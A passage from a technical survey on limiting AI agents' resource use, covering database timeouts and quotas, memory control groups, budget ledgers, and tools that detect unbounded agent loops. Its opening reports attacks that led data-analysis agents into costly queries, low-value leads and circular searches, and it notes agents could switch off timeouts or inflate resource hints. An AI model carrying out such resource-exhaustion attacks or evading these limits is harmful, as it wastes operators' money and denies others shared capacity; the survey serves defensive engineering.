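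| System | Expensive query | Reconciliation | Many low-value leads | Circular search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 4% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| DB-GPT | 32% | 20% | 28% | 56% |
| DeepAnalyze | 60% | 12% | 68% | 24% |
| LAMBDA | 36% | 16% | 48% | 52% |
| Databricks Genie | 24% | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| BigQuery's agent | 12% | Not tested | 16% | 0% |

DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, so its low rates don't indicate a good defence. The figures for the two commercial services are hard to interpret because, according to the paper, only the open-source agents provided the token counts and running times needed for the comparison, and the paper doesn't explain how it judged success on the others. A fivefold increase also isn't always wasteful, since a user who asks for an exhaustive search should expect it to use more computation.

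LAMBDA had no way to cancel a running query, and eight of the 25 expensive-query attacks on it ran until the researchers' 30-minute cut-off. One of the eight joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a matching condition, which gives 1.9 × 10¹⁴ pairs, and the agent was unresponsive for the full half hour. Successful expensive-query attacks took 46 times as long as ordinary work on average, and the factor would have been higher without the cut-off.

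Switching models makes some of these attacks less successful. DB-GPT normally ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. When it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash instead, the success rate of attacks that cause circular searches fell from 56% to 8% or less, and the rate for attacks that cause computationally heavy queries fell from 32% to between 8% and 24%. But GPT-5.2 pursued low-value leads slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

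### Five limits and three requests

Database limits count different things, so a request can pass one easily and violate another. The table applies five possible limits to three invented requests:

- The self-join looks for the ten most similar pairs among the 30 million customers. At 100 bytes per customer, it reads 3 GB.
- The chain consists of 400 queries. Each takes 8 seconds and reads 5 GB.
- The preview shows ten rows from a table of 2 billion rows. It takes 20 seconds and reads the whole table, which is 2 TB.

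| Limit | Self-join | Chain | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds per query | Stops it after 30 seconds | No effect | No effect |
| 1,000 rows per result | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 10 billion rows or pairs per query, as estimated in advance | Refuses it | No effect | No effect |
| 100 GB read per query | No effect | No effect | Refuses it |
| 1 TB read per day | No effect | Stops it after 200 queries | Refuses it |

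**Timeouts.** The database PostgreSQL has a setting, `statement_timeout`, that aborts any statement that runs longer than a set time. According to PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults*, it is off by default. Time is counted from when the command arrives, and if one message contains several statements, the limit applies to each separately. A 30-second timeout therefore doesn't stop the chain, although its queries take 53 minutes in total. A second setting, `transaction_timeout`, limits a group of statements that run as one transaction, but the agent can start another transaction.

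The agent may also be able to switch the timeout off, because users can change this setting for their own sessions, according to the independent reference postgresqlco.nf. An administrator can attach a timeout to the agent's account, as a 2024 reply on PostgreSQL's mailing list explains, but this only sets the starting value. To enforce the timeout, the host has to block commands that change settings, or a separate program has to cancel slow queries.

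**Row limits.** A limit on rows keeps the result short for the model, but the database may have to do as much work as it would without the limit. To return the ten most similar pairs, it must first compare every pair. An average over a whole table is only one row, so a row limit doesn't reduce the work needed to compute it. In BigQuery, Google's cloud database, adding `LIMIT 10` to a query usually doesn't reduce the data it reads. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* explains that the customer still pays for a full read unless the table is clustered, meaning that BigQuery stores related rows together and can stop reading once it has enough. This is expensive for agents because they often look at a few rows to see what a table contains. BigQuery has a free preview function for this, which a host could offer as a tool.

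**Planner estimates.** Before a database runs a query, its planner estimates how many rows each step will produce, so that it can choose the method that takes the least work. A host can request this estimate and refuse the query if the number is too high. This works for the self-join because the planner can calculate the number of pairs from the size of the table.

A planner's estimates can be badly wrong when some values are much more common than others. Suppose the 30 million customers have 10 million different phone numbers, and a query matches customers with the same number. A planner that assumes an even spread estimates n²/d pairs, where n is the number of rows and d the number of distinct values, which gives 90 million. A data supplier then adds 300,000 customers who all have the same placeholder number. The estimate rises only to 92 million, but the new rows alone form 300,000² =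 90 billion pairs. A planner can avoid this mistake if it has up-to-date statistics on very common values. Errors also multiply across joins, so a query with three joins, each underestimated by a factor of 10, can produce 1,000 times as many rows as estimated.

Some queries also call a language model on individual rows, which costs far more than ordinary database work. *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (Nie, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find the eight youngest Japanese Formula 1 drivers. One calls the model on every driver, and the other narrows the list first and costs a twentieth as much. An estimate that covers only the database work would miss most of this difference.

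Under BigQuery's on-demand pricing, customers pay for the data their queries read and can limit how much each query reads. BigQuery estimates the amount in advance and rejects the query without charge if the estimate exceeds the limit. For clustered tables, the estimate is an upper bound, so Google Cloud warns that BigQuery may reject a query that would have stayed within the limit. However, the amount of data a query reads is a poor guide to how much computation it needs, and the self-join passes because it reads only 3 GB.

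A daily quota limits the total amount of data that queries can process. According to Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas*, BigQuery checks the quota before running a query, so an 11 TB query can't run under a 10 TB quota. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* lists a default of 200 TiB per day for a project and no default limit per user. An administrator can set a per-user quota, but the same value applies to every account in the project, so a strict quota for the agent would also restrict every analyst unless the agent has its own project.

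These quotas apply only to on-demand pricing. Customers who instead pay for computing capacity can cap how much their queries use at once, but a long query can still occupy that capacity for hours.

Quotas for each user also require the database to identify the user behind each query. Wang and colleagues note that many agents connect through one shared account. One person's chain of queries can then use up everybody's quota for the day.

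**Read-only access.** A read-only transaction in PostgreSQL can't change ordinary tables, but it doesn't limit how much data a query reads, and all three requests in the table only read data. A read-only replica, a separate copy of the database, gives more protection because a heavy query there doesn't take processing time from the main database. The query can still slow down other users of the copy.

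### A budget in seconds

A host can strictly cap database time by combining a timeout with the reservation method described earlier. For example, it could give a run 600 seconds of database time and reserve the full 30-second timeout before each query.

The agent could then attempt the self-join at most 20 times, and the chain would stop after 72 queries instead of 400, with 24 seconds left. Of 100 queries sent at once, only 20 could start. The cap works only if the database cancels a query when its time is up, which LAMBDA's setup couldn't do. The 20-second preview would still be allowed, so a database that charges by the byte also needs a byte limit.

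## CPU and memory used by an agent's tools

When an agent compiles a program or runs its tests, it uses processor time and memory on the machine where it works. Both cost money, but a token count doesn't include them. According to *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), processor and memory costs made up 16% of the total bill for a set of command-line tasks with GPT-6 Sol, and 74% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. A cap on model spending would therefore not cover most of the bill with Luna.

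Operators usually run each agent in a container, which separates its files and processes from others on the same machine, and set one memory limit for the whole container. A single limit suits coding agents badly because their tool calls need very different amounts of memory, for example to read a file or run a compiler.

### How unevenly agents use memory

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured Claude Code's processor and memory use on 111 software engineering tasks. They ran all the tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and repeated 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 144 runs. They set no limits on the containers and recorded usage once a second.

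The model took 40% to 45% of a run's time, tool calls took 13% to 24%, and starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48%. The paper's headline figure of 55% to 60% for work outside the model includes both tool calls and start-up, and start-up is the larger part.

Between tool calls, the agent used about 185 MB of memory. Tests and software installations raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. Memory use depended on the command rather than the tool. Git commands and test runs both go through the Bash tool, but a Git command added 13.5 MB on average, while one test run in twenty added more than 518 MB with Haiku.

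In the most extreme task, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. Zheng and colleagues compare this with typical ratios of 2 to 3 for other cloud software. That exaggerates the contrast, since some of their tasks never used more than about 200 MB. Still, a single memory limit works poorly for a task like this one. With 4 GB per container, 32 such agents would reserve all the memory of a 128 GB machine and use about 8 GB of it on average. If the limit were near the average instead, Linux would kill the tests, and possibly the agent too.

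Forecasts are little help in setting memory limits. Peak memory had almost no correlation with the number of model turns or output tokens, so a token budget doesn't limit memory even indirectly. Repeated commands can also leave up to 502 MB of memory occupied, so a limit that is high enough for the first test run may be too low for the fifth. Almost all runs contained at least three test commands in a row, and one contained 56. Zheng and colleagues call these retry loops, but an agent that edits code and reruns the tests after each change would produce the same pattern.

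### What Linux can do to a process

Linux can organise processes into a tree of control groups, or cgroups, which *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) documents. A limit on one group also covers all the groups below it. An operator has several ways to control a group:

| Control | What happens to the processes | What happens to their memory |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high`, the soft threshold | They slow down while Linux tries to free memory | It can still grow past the threshold |
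| `memory.max`, the hard threshold | Linux kills one or more if it can't free enough | It can't grow past the threshold |
| `cgroup.freeze` | They pause until someone unfreezes them | They keep it |
| `cgroup.kill` | They all end | Linux frees it |

A monitoring program could adjust these settings as memory use changes, but it needs tens of milliseconds to notice a problem and respond. At the fastest growth rate Zheng and colleagues measured, about 3 GB per second, a process takes another 150 MB during a 50-millisecond delay, which could be too much for a crowded machine. Their argument that the burst has passed before the program can respond is weaker, because they also found that bursts last one to two seconds.

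AgentCgroup therefore makes the decision inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses eBPF, a way to load small programs that the kernel checks for safety and runs at fixed points. When a group exceeds its soft threshold, an eBPF program sets how many milliseconds the kernel delays the process. A second eBPF program determines which tool calls get processor time first.

The memory part doesn't work on a standard Linux kernel because it depends on changes that Zhu (2026) proposed in *mm* in January. In May, Zhu was still asking other developers for comments on the seventh version, which included a way to delay a process even before it reaches the soft threshold.

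### One test run from start to finish

Suppose an agent wants to run a full test suite that needs 2 GB. AgentCgroup handles the call like this:

1. The agent can attach a hint to the command, such as "memory:high" for a test suite or "memory:low" for reading a file.
2. A wrapper around Bash intercepts the command, creates a new control group inside the agent's own group and starts the tests there. It sets the soft threshold according to the hint.
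3. If the tests exceed the threshold, the eBPF program slows them down. If memory remains short, AgentCgroup can freeze a low-priority call so that more important work continues.
4. If Linux kills the tests anyway, or the delays keep them from making progress, the wrapper adds a message to the command's error output. The message can give the peak memory use and suggest a smaller task.
5. The host returns this output to the model as the tool result, and the agent can run the tests one file at a time instead.

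When the command ends, the wrapper records its duration and peak memory and removes the group.

The main benefit is that Linux can stop the tests without stopping the agent. If the agent is lost, a host can still have its conversation stored, and TideSand saves the state of an entire container. Zheng and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they call losing an agent especially harmful because nobody can save and restore its context.

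The hint is advisory, like the budgets that a host reports to the model. An agent that declares "high" for every command gets looser thresholds, so the group above still needs a hard limit. The agent might also repeat the command that failed, so a step limit is needed as well as a memory limit. The wrapper creates groups only for commands that go through Bash. With GLM, a third of the large jumps in memory happened outside tool calls.

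### The evaluation of AgentCgroup

Zheng and colleagues tested the memory controls by replaying three recordings from their measurements at 50 times the original speed. One had high priority and peaked at 421 MB. The other two had low priority and peaked at 406 MB each, so the three together could need 1,233 MB.

With 1,100 MB of memory available and no controls, Linux killed one of the two low-priority processes. With AgentCgroup, which delayed the low-priority processes 239 times, all three processes finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup reduced the 95th percentile of the high-priority process's waits for memory from 71 to 50 milliseconds, or 29%.

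The experiment shows that delaying one process can save another, but it involved only three processes, so the rise in survival from 66% to 100% means that one more process survived. The baseline had no isolation, so the experiment can't show how much eBPF adds to ordinary soft thresholds. It also ran at 50 times normal speed, which shortens a two-second burst to 40 milliseconds and makes the waiting times a poor guide to normal use.

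With a recording, there is also no agent to read an error message and choose a smaller test. The experiment therefore didn't test the hints or the retry message, which are the parts of the design that depend on the agent.

### Waiting instead of slowing down

Slowing a tool call is harmless if the agent only needs to know whether its tests pass. But some agents try to make programs faster and rely on measured running times. If a program gets six processor cores instead of ten, the agent may wrongly conclude that its latest change made the program slower.

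TideSand tries to avoid this by delaying the start of a call. It runs a proxy between the agent and the model. When the model requests a demanding tool call, the proxy holds back the model's response until enough capacity is free, which looks to the agent like a slow model.

The scheduler predicts how many cores a call will need from the highest peak in the agent's last three demanding calls. If the prediction is at least half the agent's limit, it reserves the full limit. It starts a call only if total use would stay within 70% of the machine's cores. On a machine with 50 cores, a call predicted to need eight cores waits until the other calls use no more than 27. This resembles reserving tokens before a model call, except that the reservation is often a prediction and can be too low. TideSand therefore saves the state of some containers beforehand. If the machine becomes overloaded, TideSand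 can stop a call, restore the saved state and try again later. It did this to at most 0.44% of calls.

When memory runs short and an agent is waiting for the model, TideSand also moves that agent's memory to disk, then loads it back before the agent's next tool call.

Li and colleagues tested TideSand with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three sets of tasks. They measured fidelity, the share of tool calls that took less than 10% longer than the slowest of five undisturbed runs. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserved each agent's full allowance throughout its run, with similar fidelity.

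AgentCgroup's fidelity ranged from 52% to 84%, which was 9% to 42% below TideSand's. Its throughput was within 11% of that of a simple policy that accepts new agents until the machine is full. However, Li and colleagues tested their own port of AgentCgroup, which differs from the original in important ways.

| | Original AgentCgroup | Port in the TideSand tests |
|---|---|---|
| Memory threshold applies to | Each Bash command | The agent's whole container |
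| Decisions on delays | eBPF program inside the kernel | Control program outside the kernel |
| Source of the hint | The agent | Fixed rules for types of command |
| After a long delay | The agent can choose a smaller task | The same call gets a looser threshold after 30 seconds |

The port of AgentCgroup lacks two of its three main ideas, separate groups for each call and fast reactions in the kernel, and only imitates the third, the agent's response to feedback. It also classed everything except light commands and package downloads as "high", so many demanding calls would have had equal priority. The results are weak evidence of how the original would perform. But the objection to slowing calls also applies to the original, because any delay during a call changes the time that the agent measures.

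Li and colleagues rescored identical solutions to 32 program-optimisation tasks on a machine running too many agents, and the scores rose by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. With TideSand, the scores fell by 4% on average. The test did not include AgentCgroup.

### One ledger along a chain of processes

Both systems divide a machine's capacity at each moment, but an agent could stay within its share and still run for weeks. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, a type of host, that also keeps running totals. Its ledger records model and tool calls, tokens, bytes read and written, bytes exchanged with MCP servers, processor time, elapsed time and peak memory.

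An agent in this system can start child processes, which can start their own. The runtime counts the resources a process uses against that process and every process above it. Suppose a parent may use 60 seconds of processor time and each of its two children may use 40. If the first child uses 35 seconds, the second can use only 25. The parent's limit therefore holds even though the children's limits add up to more.

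Memory doesn't add up the same way, because the operating system reclaims a process's memory when the process ends. If two child processes run one after the other and each uses 2 GB, they never occupy more than 2 GB at once.

Before an operation, the runtime can reserve the most that it might use and settle the difference afterwards. If the runtime crashes in between, it may not know whether the operation took place. After a restart, it distinguishes three cases:

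- If it has no record of a planned operation, it never started one.
- If it has a record and proof that the operation never started, it cancels the plan and releases the reservation.
- If the operation may have started, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the operation. Without a better measurement, it charges the full reservation.

For example, if a command with 20 seconds of processor time reserved crashes after two, the ledger may still record 20. This wastes some of the budget but never undercounts, as long as the reservation was high enough. Like Zhu and Wang's protocol for shared budgets, Agent libOS doesn't assume that nothing happened just because it received no reply. A receipt from the outside service can show what happened, but only if the developer has added a way to check it. Otherwise, a supervised task waits for a person to review it.

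Zhang simulated crashes at six points in this process, and the system recovered correctly each time without sending an operation twice. These tests didn't measure the accuracy of the processor and memory figures or how long the accounting takes. The ledger doesn't reproduce the provider's bill, because one recorded model call can include several attempts. In the tests with a real model, 189 recorded calls took 195 attempts.

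Zhang doesn't claim that the runtime isolates processes as strictly as a kernel can. A ledger that records a memory peak only after it happens can't prevent it, so a control group with a hard threshold is still useful beneath the runtime.

### Counting instructions

Agents can also write their own tools. In Agent libOS, these tools can reach files and services only through requests to the runtime, which counts the requests. But a tool can compute for hours without making a request, so a host may also want to limit its computation.

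One way to limit a tool's CPU use is to count instructions. WebAssembly is a format for programs that can run in a closed environment, and Wasmtime, a widely used program for running them, can give each one a fixed amount of "fuel". Most instructions use one unit, and Wasmtime stops the program when the fuel runs out. This requires no knowledge of what the program does, unlike proving in advance that it will stay within a limit.

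Suppose an agent writes a program to compare every pair among 30 million customers, and each comparison takes ten instructions. With a billion units of fuel, one per instruction, the program stops after 100 million of about 450 trillion comparisons. It would stop at the same point on a slow or busy machine, whereas a time limit would allow fewer comparisons there. Counting instructions slows the program somewhat, and memory needs a separate limit.

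Fuel also measures only local work. If the program sends the same comparison to a database as a query, it may use just a few thousand instructions to write the request and read the reply. The database's work uses no fuel. The host could deduct extra fuel for each outside request, but a fixed deduction would be the same for a query for one row as for a query that runs for hours.

Measures of local work don't count the computation done by a remote model. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with Haiku, the agent used an average of 13% of one processor core because the model ran on other machines. Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that an agent can look idle to the operating system while it consumes unlimited model computation. They propose separate budgets for the model's reasoning and for running tools.

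## Finding loops without a limit before an agent runs

Most of the limits described so far act while an agent is running, and they work only if a developer has put them in the right place. A missing limit is often visible in the source code, so software can look for it before the agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for "infinite agentic loops", in which a program can repeat model calls, tool calls or handovers between agents with no effective limit.

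"Infinite" means only that nothing in the code guarantees the loop will end. Most runs may still stop after a round or two because the model usually gives an answer that ends the loop.

### Why a search for loops is not enough

Programs usually repeat an action with a loop statement such as `while`, which is easy to find, but agent frameworks offer other ways to repeat actions. In LangGraph, a developer defines an agent as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are possible transitions. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example with one edge from step a to step b and another back. The code contains no loop statement, but the agent would alternate between the two steps until it reached LangGraph's own step limit.

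In AutoGen, a developer puts several agents in a group chat, and the framework passes the conversation from one to the next. Other frameworks let one agent call another as a tool, and the second may call the first. A callback, a function that the framework calls later, can also restart the agent from a different file.

Searching for loop statements would also return far too many results, since programs use loops to read incoming data or page through search results. Hou and colleagues therefore look for feedback paths, which are routes through the code where the result of an action can lead to the same action again.

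### From source code to a feedback path

IAL-Scan works in six steps:

1. It reads the Python code and translates each framework's terms into common ones. For example, `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK and `recursion_limit` in LangGraph both become limits.
2. It draws a graph of what can run after what, including transitions that only the framework creates.
3. It finds groups of nodes in which every node can lead to every other. Each group contains at least one cycle. IAL-Scan ignores exits and limits at this stage, because it only needs to know what can repeat.
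4. It keeps a group if the agent can reach it and if the cycle includes a costly action, such as a model call, or adds to stored text. It drops common harmless patterns.
5. It works out what decides whether the cycle continues, such as a counter, the model's output, a tool result or an error. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
6. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews the remaining candidates. It can remove candidates but not add any.

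The fifth step distinguishes a loop's exits from its limits. In the open-source project Bisheng, code that connects to Moonshot's models calls the model again whenever the model requests a web search, and adds each request to the history. The loop ends when the model stops requesting searches. IAL-Scan records this exit but doesn't count it as a limit, because it depends on the model's output.

### A planner that retries until its answer parses

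LiteRAG, another open-source project, has a planner with two nested loops. The inner loop calls a model until the program can parse the response as a plan in the expected format, ignoring any parsing errors. If the parsed plan is unacceptable, the outer loop returns the program to the same model call.

If the model can't produce an acceptable plan for some request, nothing in this code stops the planner. At an assumed 2 cents per call and one call every five seconds, the calls would cost about $346 a day.

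Hou and colleagues don't test any repairs, but their rules imply which limits would be sufficient.

| Added limit | Covers every way round? | Most model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 calls, counted across both loops | Yes | 5 |
| 3 calls each time the inner loop starts | No | No maximum |
| The same, plus 4 rounds of the outer loop | Yes | 12 |
| One deadline for the whole planner | Yes | Depends on the speed of the calls |
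| A timeout or maximum output length for each call | No | No maximum |
| A prompt telling the model to give up after 5 attempts | No | No maximum |

The mistake in the second row is easy to miss because the limit is right next to the model call. After three failures, the program leaves the inner loop without a plan, and the outer loop restarts the inner loop with the count at zero. Hou and colleagues describe a similar case in which a turn limit on one agent doesn't cover an outer loop where an evaluator keeps sending the work back.

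A framework's own limit can miss a loop in the same way. A virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template calls its model until the model returns either text or a tool request. After an empty answer, the program adds a request for "a real output" to the history and calls the model again. This loop appears to run inside a single LangGraph step. If so, all the repetitions would count as one step toward LangGraph's step limit.

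### What IAL-Scan found in 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, each with at least one star and built with one of eight frameworks. They left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The first five steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers independently examined each finding and discussed the few they disagreed on. They confirmed 68 findings in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

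| Pattern | Confirmed findings | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Group chats without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The six false alarms were real feedback paths with limits that IAL-Scan hadn't recognised. One agent, for example, relied on a default limit of three iterations.

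"Confirmed" means the researchers agreed after reading the code. The paper doesn't report any responses from the projects' developers or any attempt to trigger the loops in a running agent. The 23 LangGraph findings need particular care because LangGraph has a default step limit, and such a default counts as a limit under IAL-Scan's rules. A loop inside one step can run without reaching that limit, but a cycle between steps normally can't, and the paper doesn't say how many of the 23 are of each kind.

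No other tool was designed for this task, so the researchers compared IAL-Scan with two simpler uses of GPT-5.5 on the 264 projects that had candidates. In one, the coding agent Codex examined the whole project, and in the other, the model read one file at a time.

| Method | Findings reported | Share of the 68 found | Tokens per project | Time per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 of 68 | 4,200 | 31 seconds |
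| Codex | 140 | 50 of 68 | 141,900 | 116 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, file by file | 183 | 23 of 68 | 18,100 | 34 seconds |

This comparison favours IAL-Scan because it includes only the 68 loops that IAL-Scan itself found. Codex had only three minutes per project and hit a time or error limit in 75 projects. The file-by-file method read at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file. The researchers also checked 239 places that only these two methods had reported, and found seven more unlimited loops. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of the 75 known loops, but nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for loops it had missed.

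The results also vary between runs. The first five steps always gave the same 340 candidates, but in two further runs GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. Other models kept between 41 and 54. This variation makes it hard to tell how much the check for limits contributes. Without the check, the tool found 60 of the 68 loops, the same number as in one of the ordinary reruns, and the number of candidates rose only from 340 to 365. The filters for harmless loops and GPT-5.5 seem to recognise many of the limits without it. A developer can leave out the language model and keep all 68 loops, but would have to read five reports for every real loop.

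### Other ways to check agent code

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent can always reach an exit. The tool extracts the workflow graph from code written for any of four frameworks and searches backwards from the exits. If the agent can enter a step that this search never reaches, it can get trapped there. The tool found this fault in a brainstorming workflow whose agents took turns forever. The researchers wrote all 18 test workflows themselves and put faults in some of them on purpose, so the results don't show how common such faults are.

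A workflow can have an exit without having a limit on how many times it loops. Suppose a writer agent sends drafts to a reviewer agent, which either approves them or sends them back. Agentproof's check passes this workflow because approval leads to an exit. IAL-Scan's rules still require a limit on the number of drafts, because the reviewer might never approve one.

Liu (2026) describes in *λ_A* a checker for configuration files, in which developers list an agent's model, tools and step limit. The checker translates each file into a small formal language and looks for missing parts. Checking only these files gives many false alarms, because developers often define the parts that seem missing in Python code. In a sample of 50 reported errors, 27 were real, a precision of 54%. When the checker also read the Python code, precision rose to 96%.

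Liu also proves that a loop with a limit of n rounds ends within n rounds, provided every call returns. The loop then costs at most n times as much as its most expensive call. Liu assumes one model or tool call per round in the proof but allows for two in the tests. If each call costs up to a cent, an agent with 20 rounds could spend 40 cents, not the 20 cents in Liu's example.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) checks whether each step of a workflow has what it needs from the earlier steps, assuming the model carries out every step correctly. A loop can pass that check and still have no limit.

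### How common such loops are

The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of those that Hou and colleagues scanned. This percentage is not an estimate of how common unlimited loops are, because IAL-Scan reports only loops that it can recognise from the code, and the number it misses is unknown. Public projects may also differ from the agents that companies run privately. Still, the low percentage is some evidence that most projects of this kind don't have an obvious unlimited loop, perhaps because frameworks set limits by default.

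Other scans give much higher figures. Liu examined 835 agent configurations and at first flagged 483 for having no tool that ends the run. Of these, 300 used frameworks that end runs in their own code, and 95 had a limit on iterations. The remaining 88, or 10.5% of all the configurations, had no stopping mechanism that the checker could find. Inkog's *State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) lists 3,312 "infinite loop" findings in 391 repositories, an average of more than eight per repository. This count comes from Inkog's own scanner and isn't comparable with counts of loops that researchers have confirmed by hand. Such large differences are probably due more to what each checker counts as a loop or a limit than to the agents.

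These figures don't measure how often a loop gets out of control in use. Khan's catalogue of overruns shows that retry loops cost users money, but a project can contain such a loop for years without receiving the input that would keep it going.

### What a checker cannot decide

Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will stop. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

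IAL-Scan instead does a simpler check for whether a recognisable limit covers a cycle, so it can flag a loop that is certain to end for a reason it can't detect. Developers can avoid the general problem by using a language that can't express an unlimited loop, but the agents in this study are written in Python, which allows such loops.

Agents are also harder to analyze because the model's responses aren't in the code. An analysis can show at most whether a loop will end regardless of what the model returns. The loop in LiteRAG's planner isn't guaranteed to end, but the code can't show how often the model will fail to produce a usable plan.

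A loop can also have a limit that is far too high. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* shows developers how to raise LangGraph's limit, with 1,000 steps as the example. If model and tool steps alternate, that allows 500 model calls. With the inputs of the running example and a large enough context window, those calls would use about 126 million input tokens, which at Claude Opus 5.5's prices would cost $503 without caching or about $28 with it. IAL-Scan has a category for weak limits, but the paper doesn't specify how high a limit must be to count as weak.

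In that example, the developer sets the limit when starting the graph, so the value could come from a settings file that the checker doesn't read. IAL-Scan accepts limits that depend on configuration. A project could therefore pass the check and still run with a limit of a million steps.

IAL-Scan also doesn't cover agents written in other languages or built on frameworks it doesn't model. Even within a supported framework, it sometimes can't determine which function the framework will call. It then leaves that connection unresolved, and the graph may not show a cycle that runs through it.

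Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, point out that an agent can also change after the check, by revising its plans, instructions or generated code during a run. Xavier and colleagues would check the graph again after each change. Barke and Murali also want software to track spending during the run, because a series of purchases can exceed a budget even if each one is valid.

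## Programs with a proven bound on their calls

IAL-Scan searches finished code for missing limits. A developer can instead write the agent in a restricted language, in which every valid program has a proven bound. Proving that a program makes at most 20 calls can be easy, but that bound doesn't limit the computation if the calls keep getting longer.

A useful bound has to cover the length of queries and answers as well as their number. Suppose a program starts with a 20-symbol query, each answer is twice as long as its query, and the program sends each answer back as the next query. The first answer has 40 symbols, and the twentieth has 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million. An agent could do something similar by asking a tool to expand an outline and then repeatedly asking it to expand the result.

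### How long the answers can get

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an outside source that a program can query but not inspect. An agent's oracle could be a search engine, a database or a language model. The running time of a program with an oracle depends on the oracle as well as the input, because longer answers take longer to process.

The theory therefore describes an oracle φ by its size function L. L(n) is the length of the longest answer to any query of at most n symbols:

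L(n) = the largest |φ(x)| over all queries x with |x| ≤ n.

The oracle in the example has L(n) = 2n. An oracle that only answers 0 or 1 has L(n) = 1.

An ordinary polynomial, such as n² + 3n, combines n and constants by addition and multiplication. A second-order polynomial can also apply L, for example

P(L, n) = n · L(n) + L(L(n)).

The last term is the longest answer the program can get by sending an earlier answer back as a query. With 20 input symbols and the doubling oracle, P is 20 × 40 + 80 = 880. With an oracle that squares the length, it is 20 × 400 + 160,000 = 168,000.

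*A Tier-Based Typed Programming Language Characterizing Feasible Functionals* (Hainry, Kapron and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kapron and Cook used this idea in the 1990s to define which programs with oracles are feasible. The standard counterpart of polynomial time for such programs is the class of basic feasible functionals. Kapron and Cook showed that this class contains exactly what a program can compute in time bounded by a second-order polynomial in L and n.

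In any such polynomial, L is nested a fixed number of times. If the doubling program makes one call for every symbol of its input, L is nested n times and the last answer has n · 2ⁿ symbols, which is about 32 billion when the input has 30 symbols instead of 20. No second-order polynomial can bound that length for all n.

An alternative definition by Cook limits the number of steps relative to the length of the input and of the longest answer received. It accepts the doubling program, because processing 21 million symbols is not much for a program that received an answer of that length. Kapron and Steinberg later ruled out such programs by also requiring that a program send a query longer than all earlier ones only a constant number of times. The doubling program does so at every call.

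Feasible programs can still require a great deal of computation. A program that always makes exactly 20 calls is feasible even with the doubling oracle, because its last answer is about a million times as long as the input and a million is a constant. The theory also leaves out the oracle's own work. Danner and Royer, in *Time-complexity semantics for feasible affine recursions*, measure the time for an oracle call by the length of the answer, so a database query that compares 900 trillion pairs and returns one number would count as taking almost no time.

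### A language that keeps queries from growing

Testing can't determine L for a real service, because it would require trying every possible query. Hainry and colleagues avoid the problem with a small programming language whose type checker accepts only programs in which queries can't keep growing. The programmer doesn't have to know L or state a bound on the running time.

The checker assigns each variable a tier, which is a whole number, and applies three main rules:

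- A program can copy data to a variable of the same tier or a lower one, but not to a higher one.
- Inside a loop, data that can grow, including any answer from the oracle, must have a lower tier than the loop's condition.
- Every oracle call names a variable whose length limits the query, and this variable must have the tier of the outermost loop.

Here is the doubling program, with x as the counter:

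```
while (x > 0) {
    y := oracle(y, limited to the length of y)
    x := x without its first symbol
}
```

The variable y limits the query, so it needs the same tier as the loop. It also receives the answer, so it needs a lower tier. No tier satisfies both conditions, so the checker rejects the program.

The programmer can fix this by keeping an unchanged copy of the input, z, and limiting the query to the length of z. The language then cuts every query to 20 symbols and adds a one-symbol end marker. Twenty calls send 420 symbols in total and receive 840. But the program now discards part of each answer before the next call, so it computes something different, and the checker can't determine whether the discarded part mattered.

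Queries can still grow, but only a limited number of times. A program can use an answer from one loop as the length limit in a later loop of a lower tier. The program's text fixes the number of tiers, which limits how often this can happen, just as a second-order polynomial fixes how deeply L is nested.

Hainry and colleagues prove that every program that passes the check and terminates is feasible. They also prove the converse, that combinations of such programs with simple functions can compute every basic feasible functional. The check's running time grows at most with the cube of the program's length, which is fast enough for practical use. It rejects some harmless programs, which is unavoidable because no algorithm can recognise exactly the programs that run in polynomial time.

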